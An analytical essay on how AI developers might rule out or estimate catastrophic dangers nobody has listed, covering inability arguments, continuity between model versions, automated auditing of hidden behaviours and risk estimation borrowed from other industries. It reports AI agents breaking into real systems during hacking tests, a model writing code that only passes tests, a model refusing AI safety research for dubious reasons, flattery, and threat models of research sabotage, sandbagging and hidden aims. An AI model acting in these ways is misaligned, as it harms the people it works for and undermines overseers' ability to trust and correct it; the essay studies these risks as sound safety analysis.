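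No unlisted danger from AI has yet been catastrophic. Anthropic reports that in the worst of its incidents, a model gained access to several hundred rows of a company's data. AISI found no real-world harm from its agents' actions. None of the five cases came close to OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

Some of this was luck. AISI said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on the vigilance of individual people, and OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot". One of Anthropic's models stopped its attack when it identified the target as real, but when researchers reran the episode from earlier points, it usually continued the attack.

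The absence of a catastrophe is also weaker evidence than it may seem. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so language models have been widely used for about four years. If catastrophes from unlisted dangers happened at random and at a constant rate, four years without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.75 a year. This is the 3/n calculation again, with years in place of attempts. The rate probably isn't constant either, because the models keep changing. According to Anthropic, language models went in one year from being unable to break the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed for years.

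## Ruling out unlisted dangers by showing a model lacks general abilities

A developer may be able to rule out dangers it has never thought of. Suppose causing a catastrophe always requires long, complicated tasks, and a model can't stay on task for more than an hour. Then the model can't cause a catastrophe by itself, and the developer doesn't have to list the ways one could happen.

Some arguments of this kind are beyond dispute. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) gives the trivial example that anyone who knows the design and training data of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, can conclude that it cannot process audio. This rules out every harm that would require the model to process audio, including harms nobody has described. For a modern model, the developer has to find a weakness that rules out a much wider range of harms.

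### Does every route need the same ability?

Written out, the argument is short:

1. Every route by which the model could cause a catastrophe requires a certain general ability.
2. The model lacks that ability.
3. Therefore, the model cannot cause a catastrophe by any route, named or unnamed.

The conclusion follows if the model lacks the ability and every route to catastrophe requires it. Tests can help to show that the model lacks the ability, subject to the usual problems of elicitation, but they can't show that every route requires it, because that depends on how catastrophes happen. A developer can't show this by checking that every route on its own list involves long tasks either, since the dispute is about the routes that aren't on the list.

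A better reason is that catastrophes are large and people resist them, so whoever causes one probably has to complete many steps, recover from setbacks and avoid being caught. Anthropic relied on this idea in its February 2026 risk report, arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 probably lacked the long-term agency needed to cause a major catastrophe despite the company's safeguards. It examined eight pathways in detail and expected the same limits to make other pathways less likely too.

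But one of those eight pathways doesn't require long tasks. A model that did much of a company's safety research could undermine it by doing slightly worse work whenever it had the chance, for example by writing buggy code or proposing unpromising experiments. Anthropic says each of these actions could be quite simple, although the model would have to repeat them very often without its performance looking suspicious. Anthropic acknowledges that its argument from the difficulty of complex sabotage doesn't directly address this pathway. It relies mainly on the claim that the model probably has no tendency to behave this way.

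There are other exceptions. A person can supply the ability the model lacks, such as the patience to manage a project for months while the model answers technical questions. Several agents can pool their work, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face breach. A harm like sycophancy can also build up over millions of short conversations.

The argument is therefore stronger for models acting alone than for misuse, so it usefully complements lists of dangers, which Barnett and Thiergart think are harder to complete for autonomous systems than for human attackers.

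A developer can also retreat from "every route" to "nearly every route". Let s be the share of catastrophic risk that comes from routes requiring the ability, and q the chance that the model has the ability despite failing the tests. If the model certainly cannot use those routes without the ability, the fraction of the original risk that remains is:

(1 − s) + sq

If s is 90% and q is 10%, 19% of the risk remains. Better tests would reduce q, but even perfect tests would leave the 10% that doesn't depend on the ability. Anthropic also stops short of claiming to cover all the risk. It expects the "overwhelming majority" of the relevant risk to pass through its eight pathways, or through similar ones that the same factors would mitigate. It doesn't give a figure, and any figure would be hard to check because that would require estimating the risk from unlisted routes.

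### Predicting failure on tests nobody has written

If a model's weakness in the areas a developer has tested reliably predicts weakness elsewhere, the developer might not need to find one ability that every route to harm requires.

Balesni and colleagues base such an argument on a map of the abilities that could let a model cause harm and how those abilities depend on each other. For the argument to hold, the map has to include all the relevant abilities, and the tests have to cover everything on it. If some tests are missing, the developer must be confident that poor results on the existing tests are "highly predictive" of poor results on the missing ones.

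Strictly, this alternative deals with abilities that threat modelling has identified but that have no test. It does not remove the need for threat modelling to be complete, and Balesni and colleagues say there is no agreed procedure for ensuring that it is. But if a model's abilities were closely enough related, the same kind of prediction could also cover abilities that nobody had identified.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide evidence about how closely abilities move together. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as coding and mathematics. They gave each model a single number for its capability, C, and each benchmark a number for its difficulty, D, and fitted a curve of the same form as the one Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use for capabilities:

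score = σ(α(C − D))

Here α sets the steepness of the curve, and a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

This single number explained 71% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. It also explained 85% of the variation in models' "time horizons" (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 62% for the median individual benchmark. A time horizon, a measure used by METR, is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, where length means how long the task usually takes a person.

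This is good evidence that AI models have something like general ability. A model that is poor at everything we test is likely to be poor at many things we don't test. But the prediction errors are still large for a safety argument. If scores on a benchmark typically differ from their average by 20 points, a prediction that explains 71% of the variation will typically be wrong by about 11 points, which is 20 × √0.29.

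The correlations probably also make prediction look easier than it is for the best models, because the 179 models ranged from weak to strong. Height predicts reading ability fairly well among children aged five to fifteen, since older children are taller and read better, but it predicts very little within a single school class. The ten most capable models that Ho and colleagues studied were within about 0.2 units of each other in general ability, while GPT-4 and GPT-5 were 1.05 units apart. Differences in specialisation matter more among models this close. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and several did worse on one that involved images, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

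A more basic problem is that we can't infer how difficult an unlisted route to harm would be from a model's general ability. GPT-5 has an estimated capability of 2.65. If α is 3, the formula predicts that it would score about 2% on a test with a difficulty of 4, but 88% on a task with a difficulty of 2. Its failure on the hard test would not be reassuring if the unlisted danger were as easy as the second task. A limit on general ability rules out only routes harder than that limit, and nobody can measure the difficulty of a route they haven't identified.

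The tests that models fail may also be easier than they appear. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because there are few results from models that do well on them.

### Uneven abilities

Researchers call models' abilities "jagged" when they are strong at some tasks and surprisingly weak at others. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner traces the term to a study co-written by Ethan Mollick. One of her examples is an AI system that ran a small shop for Anthropic's employees. It sometimes gave customers made-up account details for payment, and it told an employee that it would be waiting by the shop in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. It also sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't looked up their price.

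A model's failure at an easy task is poor evidence that it will fail at a hard one if its strengths don't follow the human order of difficulty. Someone who had judged that system by how it ran a shop might have wrongly concluded that it was harmless.

More recent figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing code to run and serve models. Both tasks are ordinary parts of AI research, so even within one profession, the low score on writing code would have been a poor guide to how well the agents monitored training runs.

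These two figures don't prove that the agents have an unusual mixture of skills. Monitoring may be easier than writing serving code, in which case a model with one general ability would show the same gap. Under either explanation, a developer that had tested only the agents' ability to write serving code could not have inferred that they would be bad at monitoring, so it hardly matters which one is right for ruling out unlisted dangers.

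### Continuity with earlier models

Developers can also argue from experience with a model's predecessor. If millions of people have used a model without discovering a catastrophic ability or tendency, and the next model is only slightly different, it probably doesn't have one either.

Anthropic made this argument about Claude Opus 4.6 in its February report. It judged that the model differed only moderately from its closest predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, and too little to produce dramatic changes in capabilities or ways of reasoning. Opus 4.5 was already very widely used, including on Anthropic's own research systems. Anthropic staff and outside researchers had looked for signs that it had dangerous goals and had found no viable attempt at the kinds of sabotage Anthropic was worried about.

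Anthropic found this history reassuring for three reasons. First, Opus 4.5 had been bad at subtle scheming when testers tried to elicit it, so a slightly more capable model was unlikely to be able to deceive all of its testers. Second, earlier models had behaved much the same after release as before. Third, Opus 4.5 had behaved as expected in real use, which gave Anthropic more reason to trust it as a tool for evaluating its successor.

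Comparing a model's behaviour before and after release matters most for unlisted dangers, because it shows how often testing missed something. Anthropic said that the problems it saw after release, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7 writing code that merely passed the tests, had generally appeared in pre-release testing too. The closest thing to an exception it knew of was that Opus 4.5 sometimes refused, for dubious reasons, to help with AI safety research. Anthropic missed this, but the UK's AI Security Institute found it before the model's public release.

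This is better evidence than a list alone can provide, because users try things that testers don't. But it covers only problems that were noticeable and not catastrophic, and it didn't prevent later surprises, such as the break-ins by Claude models during hacking exercises.

Anthropic says it cannot use this reasoning to declare all its future models safe in advance. For the argument to hold, the predecessor must have had similar training, must not be dramatically less capable than the new model, and must have shown no significant warning signs despite close study. Even then, someone could change a model's behaviour by tampering with its training data. A model might also hide its aims for months after release, although Anthropic thought it very unlikely that current models would do this without some earlier failure revealing it.

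### When the next model is a larger jump

A model can be only slightly better than another in general but much better at one skill. Extra post-training nearly tripled the share of hacking tasks that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 could solve, so it would have been badly wrong to infer from K3's widespread use that its successor would be only slightly better at hacking.

Balesni and colleagues discuss making the steps smaller by testing models at regular intervals of general capability, so that developers can see a trend and investigate any sudden change. They propose this mainly to detect sandbagging, since a larger model that unexpectedly did no better than a smaller one might be underperforming on purpose. Frequent testing could also reveal an ability while it was still weak. For this to work, the ability has to grow predictably, and the models must differ only in their size and the computing power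 used to train or run them, which is no longer true when developers adopt new training methods.

The size of a step is also hard to measure. Balesni and colleagues suggest using "effective compute", which adjusts computing power for improvements in training methods. Ho and colleagues estimate that such improvements cut the computing power needed for a given capability about sixfold each year, but their estimates range from no reduction to a fiftyfold one. A developer that relied on this measure could therefore take a much larger step than it intended.

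Progress can also speed up. Ho and colleagues found that capabilities grew at about 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. A forecast made in September 2024 from the earlier trend would have been slightly too low for the following year, probably because developers had begun to release "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering.

Small steps also become less reassuring as they accumulate, because small risks add up. If each new model had an independent 1% chance of containing a dangerous surprise that testing misses, the chance of at least one in twenty models would be about 18%. Experience with each release can help developers notice a surprise, but only after that model is in use.

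The argument also depends on wide use of the previous model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Holding back a powerful model may be sensible, but it leaves no public experience with that model to support a continuity argument about its successor. If the company later releases a stronger model, the gap between consecutive public models will be wider than the gap between the models its staff have used.

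### How much of the argument remained in late 2026

By February 2026, the case that Anthropic's best model lacked the general abilities needed for automated research was already weak. Opus 4.6 had "saturated" most of the company's automated tests of research ability, meaning it scored too high for them to rule out the level Anthropic was worried about. On a task that involved speeding up software, Anthropic treated a 300-fold speedup as equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with new scaffolding, more than twice its result with the standard setup.

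Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought that better scaffolding and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. They said it still struggled to manage week-long tasks with the usual ambiguities and to understand the organisation's priorities. Even if the 16 had been a random sample, their answers would have shown with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 17% of staff disagreed. The survey also measured only opinions about the model's abilities, which might be wrong.

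METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes an inference that depended heavily on this survey. Anthropic inferred that the risk from its models automating any kind of research was very low because Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. This shared-ability argument covers weapons research and fields nobody has thought to test, but only if dangerous research in those fields requires at least as much general ability as an entry-level job at Anthropic. Anthropic called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected that models would probably cross the threshold in the near future.

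The August report gave even less reassurance. rud.is reported that Anthropic's best task-based research tests had saturated and that the company had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to Anthropic's main codebases. Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, but it did not think AI had doubled the pace. A LessWrong post, *AI hallucinating misleading information*, says the report showed capabilities growing faster than linearly.

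Ho and colleagues' formula converts a model's capability, C, into a time horizon of exp(3.69C − 4.58) minutes, which gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. Extending their trend for leading models from October 2025 to December 2026 gives about 45 hours, or roughly a working week. Uncertainty in the trend's slope alone gives a range of about 30 to 78 hours. Although this is an extrapolation, it also suggests that a developer can no longer assume that a leading model will fail at any task lasting more than a few hours.

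OpenAI's agents still fail often, according to the company's figures. In October 2026, they completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, they completed 35%, up from 13%. OpenAI cautions, according to EconoTimes, that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the increase does not purely reflect better models.

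These failures provide less safety if an agent can try again. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with a 35% chance of success. If one failure ends the plan, it succeeds about once in 36,000 attempts. If the agent can make three independent attempts at each step, its chance of completing a step rises to 73%, and the whole plan succeeds about once in 25 attempts. Unreliability is therefore a stronger obstacle to harm when people notice mistakes and respond to them. The argument then depends on monitoring as well as on the model's inability.

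Models may remain weak at very large projects for longer. METR (2026) describes an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and AI agents would do equally well on a problem. In July, agents generally did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, because returns on spending diminished sooner for agents. Agents might therefore still have been unable to cause a catastrophe that required a large, sustained research effort. But METR expects this pattern to end at some point, after which the expenditure horizon will no longer be well defined.

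Some general limits may also remain useful even when a model can complete long tasks. In February, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not plan complex sabotage without writing out its reasoning where monitors could see it. When the model had to answer a set of mathematics problems without written reasoning, it had a 50% chance of solving those that would take a person about 3.3 minutes. That left a much wider margin than the tests of research ability did. Anthropic would need new measurements to make the same argument about the stronger models it has built since.

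Balesni and colleagues expected inability arguments to become harder to make as models learned to handle more complex tasks and to sandbag. Their co-author Buck Shlegeris, of Redwood Research, predicted in early 2025 that such arguments would soon fail. That prediction has largely come true for the general abilities of the most capable models. It has been less accurate for particular domains, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both still relying on inability arguments about new biological threats in September 2026. The inability arguments that have lasted longest are therefore the narrow ones, which do the least to rule out dangers that nobody has listed.

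## Searching for unlisted dangers and estimating what remains

If a developer can't rule out unlisted dangers by pointing to a model's general weaknesses, it has to search for them and estimate how much danger the search has missed.

The oldest way to search for unlisted dangers is to have knowledgeable people test a model without a script. Expert testers sensed that something was off about the flattering version of GPT-4o, but OpenAI released it anyway. The UK's AI Security Institute found dubious refusals in Claude Opus 4.5 that Anthropic had missed. In both cases, people noticed a fault that no planned test covered. But there are few experts, they work slowly, and they tend to ask about things they already understand.

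### Models that write tests for other models

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes an automated search for capabilities in which one language model, the "scientist", invents tasks and another, the "subject", attempts them. The scientist looks at a sample of the tasks collected so far and proposes a new type of task, written as a short program with instructions and a way of scoring the answers. It then compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the collection and discards it unless it is "interestingly new". The subject attempts each remaining task several times, the scientist records what the subject can and can't do, and the cycle repeats.

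With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new types of task, from Sudoku to legal interpretation, for about 10 cents each. Human reviewers judged 92% of the tasks clear and valid. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues, but when it had to reverse the words of a sentence and replace "dog" with "cat", it failed to make the replacement.

These examples are curiosities, so the experiment shows that a model can find abilities and faults nobody asked about, but not that it can find dangerous ones. The search was also incomplete. About 20% of the scientist's proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds. When Lu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the scientist, it found 2,873 new types of task for the same subject. Many resembled GPT-4o's, but others involved invented languages and biology inspired by quantum physics, which GPT-4o had not proposed.

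The results of a search therefore depend on which model runs it. Repeated runs with GPT-4o as the scientist gave similar collections, so a developer could easily have concluded that the search was thorough. What those runs had missed became clear only when a different model was the scientist. Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientist models.

The automatic scores agreed well with human judgments on easier tasks but less well on very difficult ones, where a dangerous new ability would probably appear. A scientist model that can't distinguish a working attack on a cipher from a plausible failure may record the working attack as a failure. The tasks were also single exchanges of text, so a search of that kind would not have found the message board that OpenAI's agents built, which took many agents and several weeks.

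Some later methods search more efficiently but start from a narrower question. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) describes a system in which models divide a domain into capabilities, test the most informative ones and estimate the rest, but someone has to choose the domain first. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes a search that alternates between exploring widely and probing around the failures it has found, then groups those failures into patterns. An unlisted danger may well be something the model does successfully, so a search for failures could miss it.

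### How often a search finds what is there

If a search finds nothing, we need to know how often it would have found something that was there. To measure this in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each one and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

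With ordinary conversation, at least one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used another model to write many varied text openings, which the suspect model then continued outside the usual chat format.

Suppose we think a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden behaviour, and a search that would find it 58% of the time finds nothing. The chance that the model has the behaviour then falls to (0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9), or about 4.5%. This is useful evidence, but far from ruling the behaviour out. Repeating the search would help less than this formula suggests, because the same investigator with the same tools would tend to miss the same things.

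A stronger investigator than Haiku would probably find more. But Haiku started with the information that a behaviour had been planted, whereas a real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but was much less helpful with models that had learned from examples. A behaviour that arose by accident might resemble either kind.

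One of the tools ran 106 prepared scenarios, many of them about opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. Overall, it did slightly worse than ordinary conversation, at 30.9%. With the tool, the investigator identified models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without it, but identified models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 without it. Even a search for unknown behaviour can therefore depend on a list of scenarios that someone prepared.

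An investigator also has to recognise a problem when it sees one. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) tested AI judges on thousands of responses, half of which contained one of ten kinds of manipulation, such as hidden advertising or a made-up consensus. GPT-5.4 missed 18% of the manipulative responses when told which kind to look for, and 27% when asked only whether the response was manipulative. For o3, an older model, the figures were 22% and 52%.

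Giving GPT-5.4 all ten definitions at once brought its misses back down to 18%, but its false alarms rose to 21% of innocent responses, about twice the rate in either of the other conditions. So a list can help a searcher notice more manipulation, but it can also produce more false alarms. False alarms are most troublesome when manipulation is rare. If one response in 1,000 is manipulative, a judge that misses 27% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the others will raise about 137 false alarms for every real case it catches. The true figure may be lower, because some of the false alarms in the experiment were manipulation of a different kind from the one Srivastav and colleagues had planted, but an auditor would still have many flagged responses to read.

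### Learning from incidents

After release, millions of users try things that no tester thought of, and some of what they find is harmful. When one company reports a danger it didn't expect, other companies can add it to their lists. The best example so far began during testing, before any release. Anthropic found the break-ins by its Claude models only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which showed Anthropic what to look for in its own test runs.

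Collman and colleagues describe how the petroleum industry makes this routine. A risk is "unknown" if the company did not expect it, even if an employee knew about it. It becomes "known" once the company has documented it and either made a plan to reduce it or had management explicitly accept it. Investigators of accidents and near misses try to turn unknown risks into known ones. By this definition, the agents' message board was still an unknown risk at OpenAI in June 2026, although an internal team had noticed activity on it in May.

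OpenAI's governance framework now describes a similar process, in which the company takes reports from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press, and looks for the root cause of each incident. Any such process starts only after something has gone wrong and somebody has noticed. That delay is tolerable for harms that start small, but the process offers little protection against a danger whose first incident is a catastrophe, unless there is a near miss beforehand.

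### What companies have promised to look for

In late 2025, AI companies' safety policies contained almost no commitments to search for unlisted dangers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published that December by researchers at SaferAI, scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the companies monitored between two and four areas of danger. Every company scored 10% or less on commitments to identify new areas.

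Amazon and the Emirati company G42 got some credit for suggesting that red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, might turn up new risks. Nvidia said it might test for "emerging risks". But according to SaferAI, no company described a process explicitly meant to discover kinds of danger it hadn't already identified.

An important limit of the study is that it scores written commitments, not what companies do. Anthropic had described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, for example, but the researchers gave it no credit because it was missing from the company's current policy and they couldn't tell whether it had continued. The scores can also overstate what companies do. xAI promised to share its test results and then released Grok 4 without the usual report.

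Reviewers can also disagree about what a policy says. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a comparison of company policies, credits Meta with holding workshops where experts try to identify new catastrophic outcomes, and with designing new assessments when they find one. If so, a score of 10% or less seems harsh for Meta. The same comparison found no dedicated process for identifying new risks in the policies of Anthropic or xAI. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so SaferAI's score for the company applies to a version no longer in force.

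### The European Code of Practice

European law goes further than most of these policies did. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies have a strong incentive to sign the Code, because regulators will presume that those following it are complying with the Act.

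The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires every company that signs to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also compile a list of other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, taking account of incidents and near misses. The Code suggests candidates, including damage to public mental health, economic insecurity and the concentration of power.

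They then decide which candidates are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the European market, and be able to spread widely. Some cases are debatable. For example, GPT-4o's flattery could enter the list as a danger to public mental health, but a company might object that much weaker models can flatter too.

For each risk a company identifies, the Code requires open-ended tests as well as planned ones, to look for unexpected behaviour. Because the Code ties the open-ended tests to risks already on the list, they are best suited to finding new paths within a known domain. They are still valuable, since agents that attack real systems during a hacking test are one such path. The Code also requires companies to give independent evaluators free access to their best models, including versions with the fewest safeguards,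 unless a model is no riskier than one already judged safe.

If a search misses a danger, the Code relies on fast reporting. A company normally has two days to tell the authorities after learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious security breach and ten for a death.

In July 2025, CSET reported that Meta had refused to sign the Code, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic had expressed support. In its announcement, Anthropic presented the Code's requirements as building on its own scaling policy.

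OpenAI's response shows how hard the wider duty is to check. Its governance framework refers to "structured processes" for identifying systemic risks, but lists only the Code's four compulsory categories. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI looked carefully for a fifth and found nothing that qualified, or didn't look very far, because the published framework is only a summary. CSET criticises the Code for requiring companies to publish so little.

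### How often something new will turn up

We can sometimes estimate how often we will meet an unlisted danger without knowing what it is. Alan Turing and the mathematician I. J. Good developed a method for this at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, and Good published it in 1953, according to *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014). Ecologists use it to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a species they haven't seen.

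If a database contains 400 AI incidents and 12 of them are the only one of their kind, the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about 12/400, or 3%. This is because any of the 400 could have happened last, and the last incident would have been of a new kind only if it was one of those 12.

In general, if f₁ kinds have appeared exactly once in n incidents, the estimate is f₁/n. To see why it works, let pᵢ be the probability that any given incident is of kind i. The chance that kind i appears exactly once in n incidents is npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by n gives the average value of the estimate:

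Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

The true chance that the next incident is of a new kind averages Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, because kind i must be absent from the first n incidents and then appear. The two sums are almost equal when n is large. The estimate doesn't require knowing how many kinds there are or what the missing ones might be.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains how software testers can use this estimate to judge how much risk remains after a long series of tests. If no test has exposed an error, any error must be among the behaviours the program hasn't yet shown. The chance that the next test will expose an error therefore can't be higher than the chance that it will reveal a new behaviour. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) applies a refined version to language models to estimate how much knowledge they have but haven't yet expressed. This gives a rough idea of how long a knowledge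 inventory would be, but doesn't identify what would be in it.

For catastrophic risk, the method has a serious weakness because it estimates how often new kinds of incident will occur, not how bad they will be. A kind of incident that made up one in 100,000 of the total and killed a million people each time would have a 99.6% chance of being absent from a database of 400 incidents. It would raise the chance that the next incident is of a new kind by only 0.001 percentage points, so the 3% estimate would barely change, but it would add an average of ten deaths per incident.

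The method also assumes that future incidents will come from the same source as past ones. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* states this as an assumption that each item turns up at its own steady rate. The assumption fails when new models are released. If the 400 incidents involve models that could work alone for only a few minutes, they contain no information about harms that require a model to work alone for a week.

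Safety work also breaks the assumption. Suppose developers fix the faults behind 300 of the 400 incidents. Of every 100 incidents that would have happened without the fixes, 75 no longer happen, about 22 are of other known kinds, and 3 are of new kinds. New kinds therefore rise from 3% to 12% of the remaining incidents, even though the models are safer.

The estimate also depends on how narrow the incident categories are. If one category is "the model acted against its operators' wishes", it may group together several incidents that would otherwise count as one-offs, and the estimate will fall even though the incidents are the same.

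The estimate is still useful for the more modest purpose of deciding whether to keep searching. If 80 of a team's last 400 findings about a fixed model appeared only once, the team should keep searching. Lu and colleagues' figure of 20% suggests the same conclusion, although it isn't a true Good-Turing estimate, because the scientist was trying to be original rather than drawing tasks at random.

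### The catch-all probability

Incident counts can't be used to estimate how much catastrophic risk comes from unlisted dangers, so someone has to judge it. The result is called the catch-all probability, and it covers harm from all causes that have not been named. Suppose a developer gives each of four listed dangers a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and gives all unlisted dangers together a 0.4% chance. The total risk is about 0.8%. Perfect safeguards against all four listed dangers would still leave 0.4%, about half the original risk.

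The result is very sensitive to the catch-all figure, as the table shows. In each row, the four listed dangers together contribute 0.4%.

| Unlisted risk | Total at first | Total after perfect safeguards on the list | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 0.44% | 0.04% | 91% |
| 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 50% |
| 4% | 4.4% | 4% | 9% |

So people may agree about every danger on a short list and still disagree about whether the list is enough. Someone who believes the first row will want better tests for biological weapons, while someone who believes the last row will think those tests hardly matter.

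The calculation assumes that safeguards against listed dangers do nothing about unlisted ones. This is too pessimistic, because measures such as securing a model's weights also protect against unlisted misuse. In the middle row, a general safeguard that prevented half of all catastrophes, listed or not, would reduce the total from 0.8% to 0.4%. Perfect protection against every listed danger would reduce it by the same amount, but may be harder to achieve.

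### Should developers publish a total?

Collman and colleagues want developers to publish an estimate of total risk that includes a catch-all, along with the numbers behind it: how likely the company is to overlook a dangerous capability, how reliable its safeguards are, and how much risk it is willing to accept. Companies are far from doing this. SaferAI found that none of the twelve companies it assessed published probabilities for its risk scenarios, and all scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate.

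The Code of Practice comes close to the demand by requiring a company that signs to explain why the "overall systemic risk" from its model is acceptable, as well as each risk it has identified. Taken literally, that would be hard to do without some view of what the company has missed, which is roughly what Anthropic promised before 2026. But the Code lets companies express their estimates in words such as "moderate", so two people can agree on an estimate when one means 0.01% and the other 5%.

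A natural objection is that such numbers are guesses. Collman and colleagues point to NASA, which often publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure. But NASA can test an engine hundreds of times and count how often a valve sticks, while nobody can count AI catastrophes that way. A company with a product to sell could also choose a figure near the bottom of a wide range, and reporting it to one decimal place would make it look like a measurement.

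Collman and colleagues expect critics to dispute the companies' figures, and they see this as much of the reason to publish them. They accept that an estimate may be a guess, but say it should show wide uncertainty where understanding is poor.

They have the stronger argument. A company that releases a model has already judged the unlisted risk acceptable, and that judgment is no sounder if the company keeps its estimate private or never makes one. Publishing the estimates would also let outsiders add up the risk across successive models.

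The reply does show that publishing an estimate is not enough, because nobody can check an estimate of something that has never happened. Companies could make their estimates easier to judge by also forecasting more common events, such as the number of serious incidents they will have outside their listed domains in the next year. If a company predicts two and has eight, outsiders have good reason to think its catch-all estimate is also too low.

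### How other industries handle what they have missed

Nuclear engineers also begin a probabilistic risk assessment with a list of events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a power cut. They then work out what would have to fail next for the reactor core to melt. If a certain pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails once in every 1,000 attempts, that sequence should happen about once in a million years. The engineers add up the frequencies of these sequences to get a total for the plant.

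The engineers know that the total leaves out some risks. Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls this "completeness uncertainty" and distinguishes risks that analysts know about but haven't modelled from risks that nobody has identified. Analysts can often deal with the first group by extending the model or showing that the missing risk is small. They can't calculate the second group away, so regulators also insist on safety margins and "defence in depth", meaning several layers of protection that don't all depend on predicting the accident correctly. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators misunderstood what a stuck valve was doing and about half the core melted, but the containment building, a layer that doesn't have to be designed around one particular mistake, held in most of the radioactive material.

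But layers can fail together. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded its backup generators. Several reactors lost their cooling, and radioactive material escaped.

Carmakers face a problem closer to that of AI testing. The standard ISO 21448 deals with driving systems that are dangerous even though nothing has broken, such as a camera that fails to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume. It classifies driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers deal with the known hazardous scenarios by redesigning the system or restricting its use. They look for unknown ones with simulations and long drives on real roads, and keep monitoring the system after it goes on sale.

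The standard requires a manufacturer to decide in advance how much remaining risk is acceptable and then gather enough evidence that the system meets that target. It doesn't require proof that no unknown hazardous scenarios remain. One way to gather the evidence is to count kilometres without a dangerous error. By the 3/n rule, a manufacturer needs about 30 million such kilometres to be 95% confident that dangerous errors happen less than once in 10 million kilometres.

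AI developers could adopt much of this procedure. They could give the search for unknown dangers its own budget and decide beforehand what result would justify stopping. The kilometre count is harder to adopt, because roads change little from year to year, while people will use next year's model for different things. The car industry can also learn from a crash after it happens, but an AI developer can't wait for global catastrophes to check whether their rate is below a target.

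Developers could borrow from nuclear power the idea that the argument for safety should not rest on tests alone. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that AI safety cases tend to call a system safe because its developer couldn't find problems with it before release. Aircraft engineers test engines by firing birds at them, but such tests are only one part of their argument for safety, which also relies on design decisions made throughout development. This matters most for unlisted dangers, because a test can't cover a danger that nobody has thought of, but a design decision might, such as running agents on machines with no physical connection to the internet.

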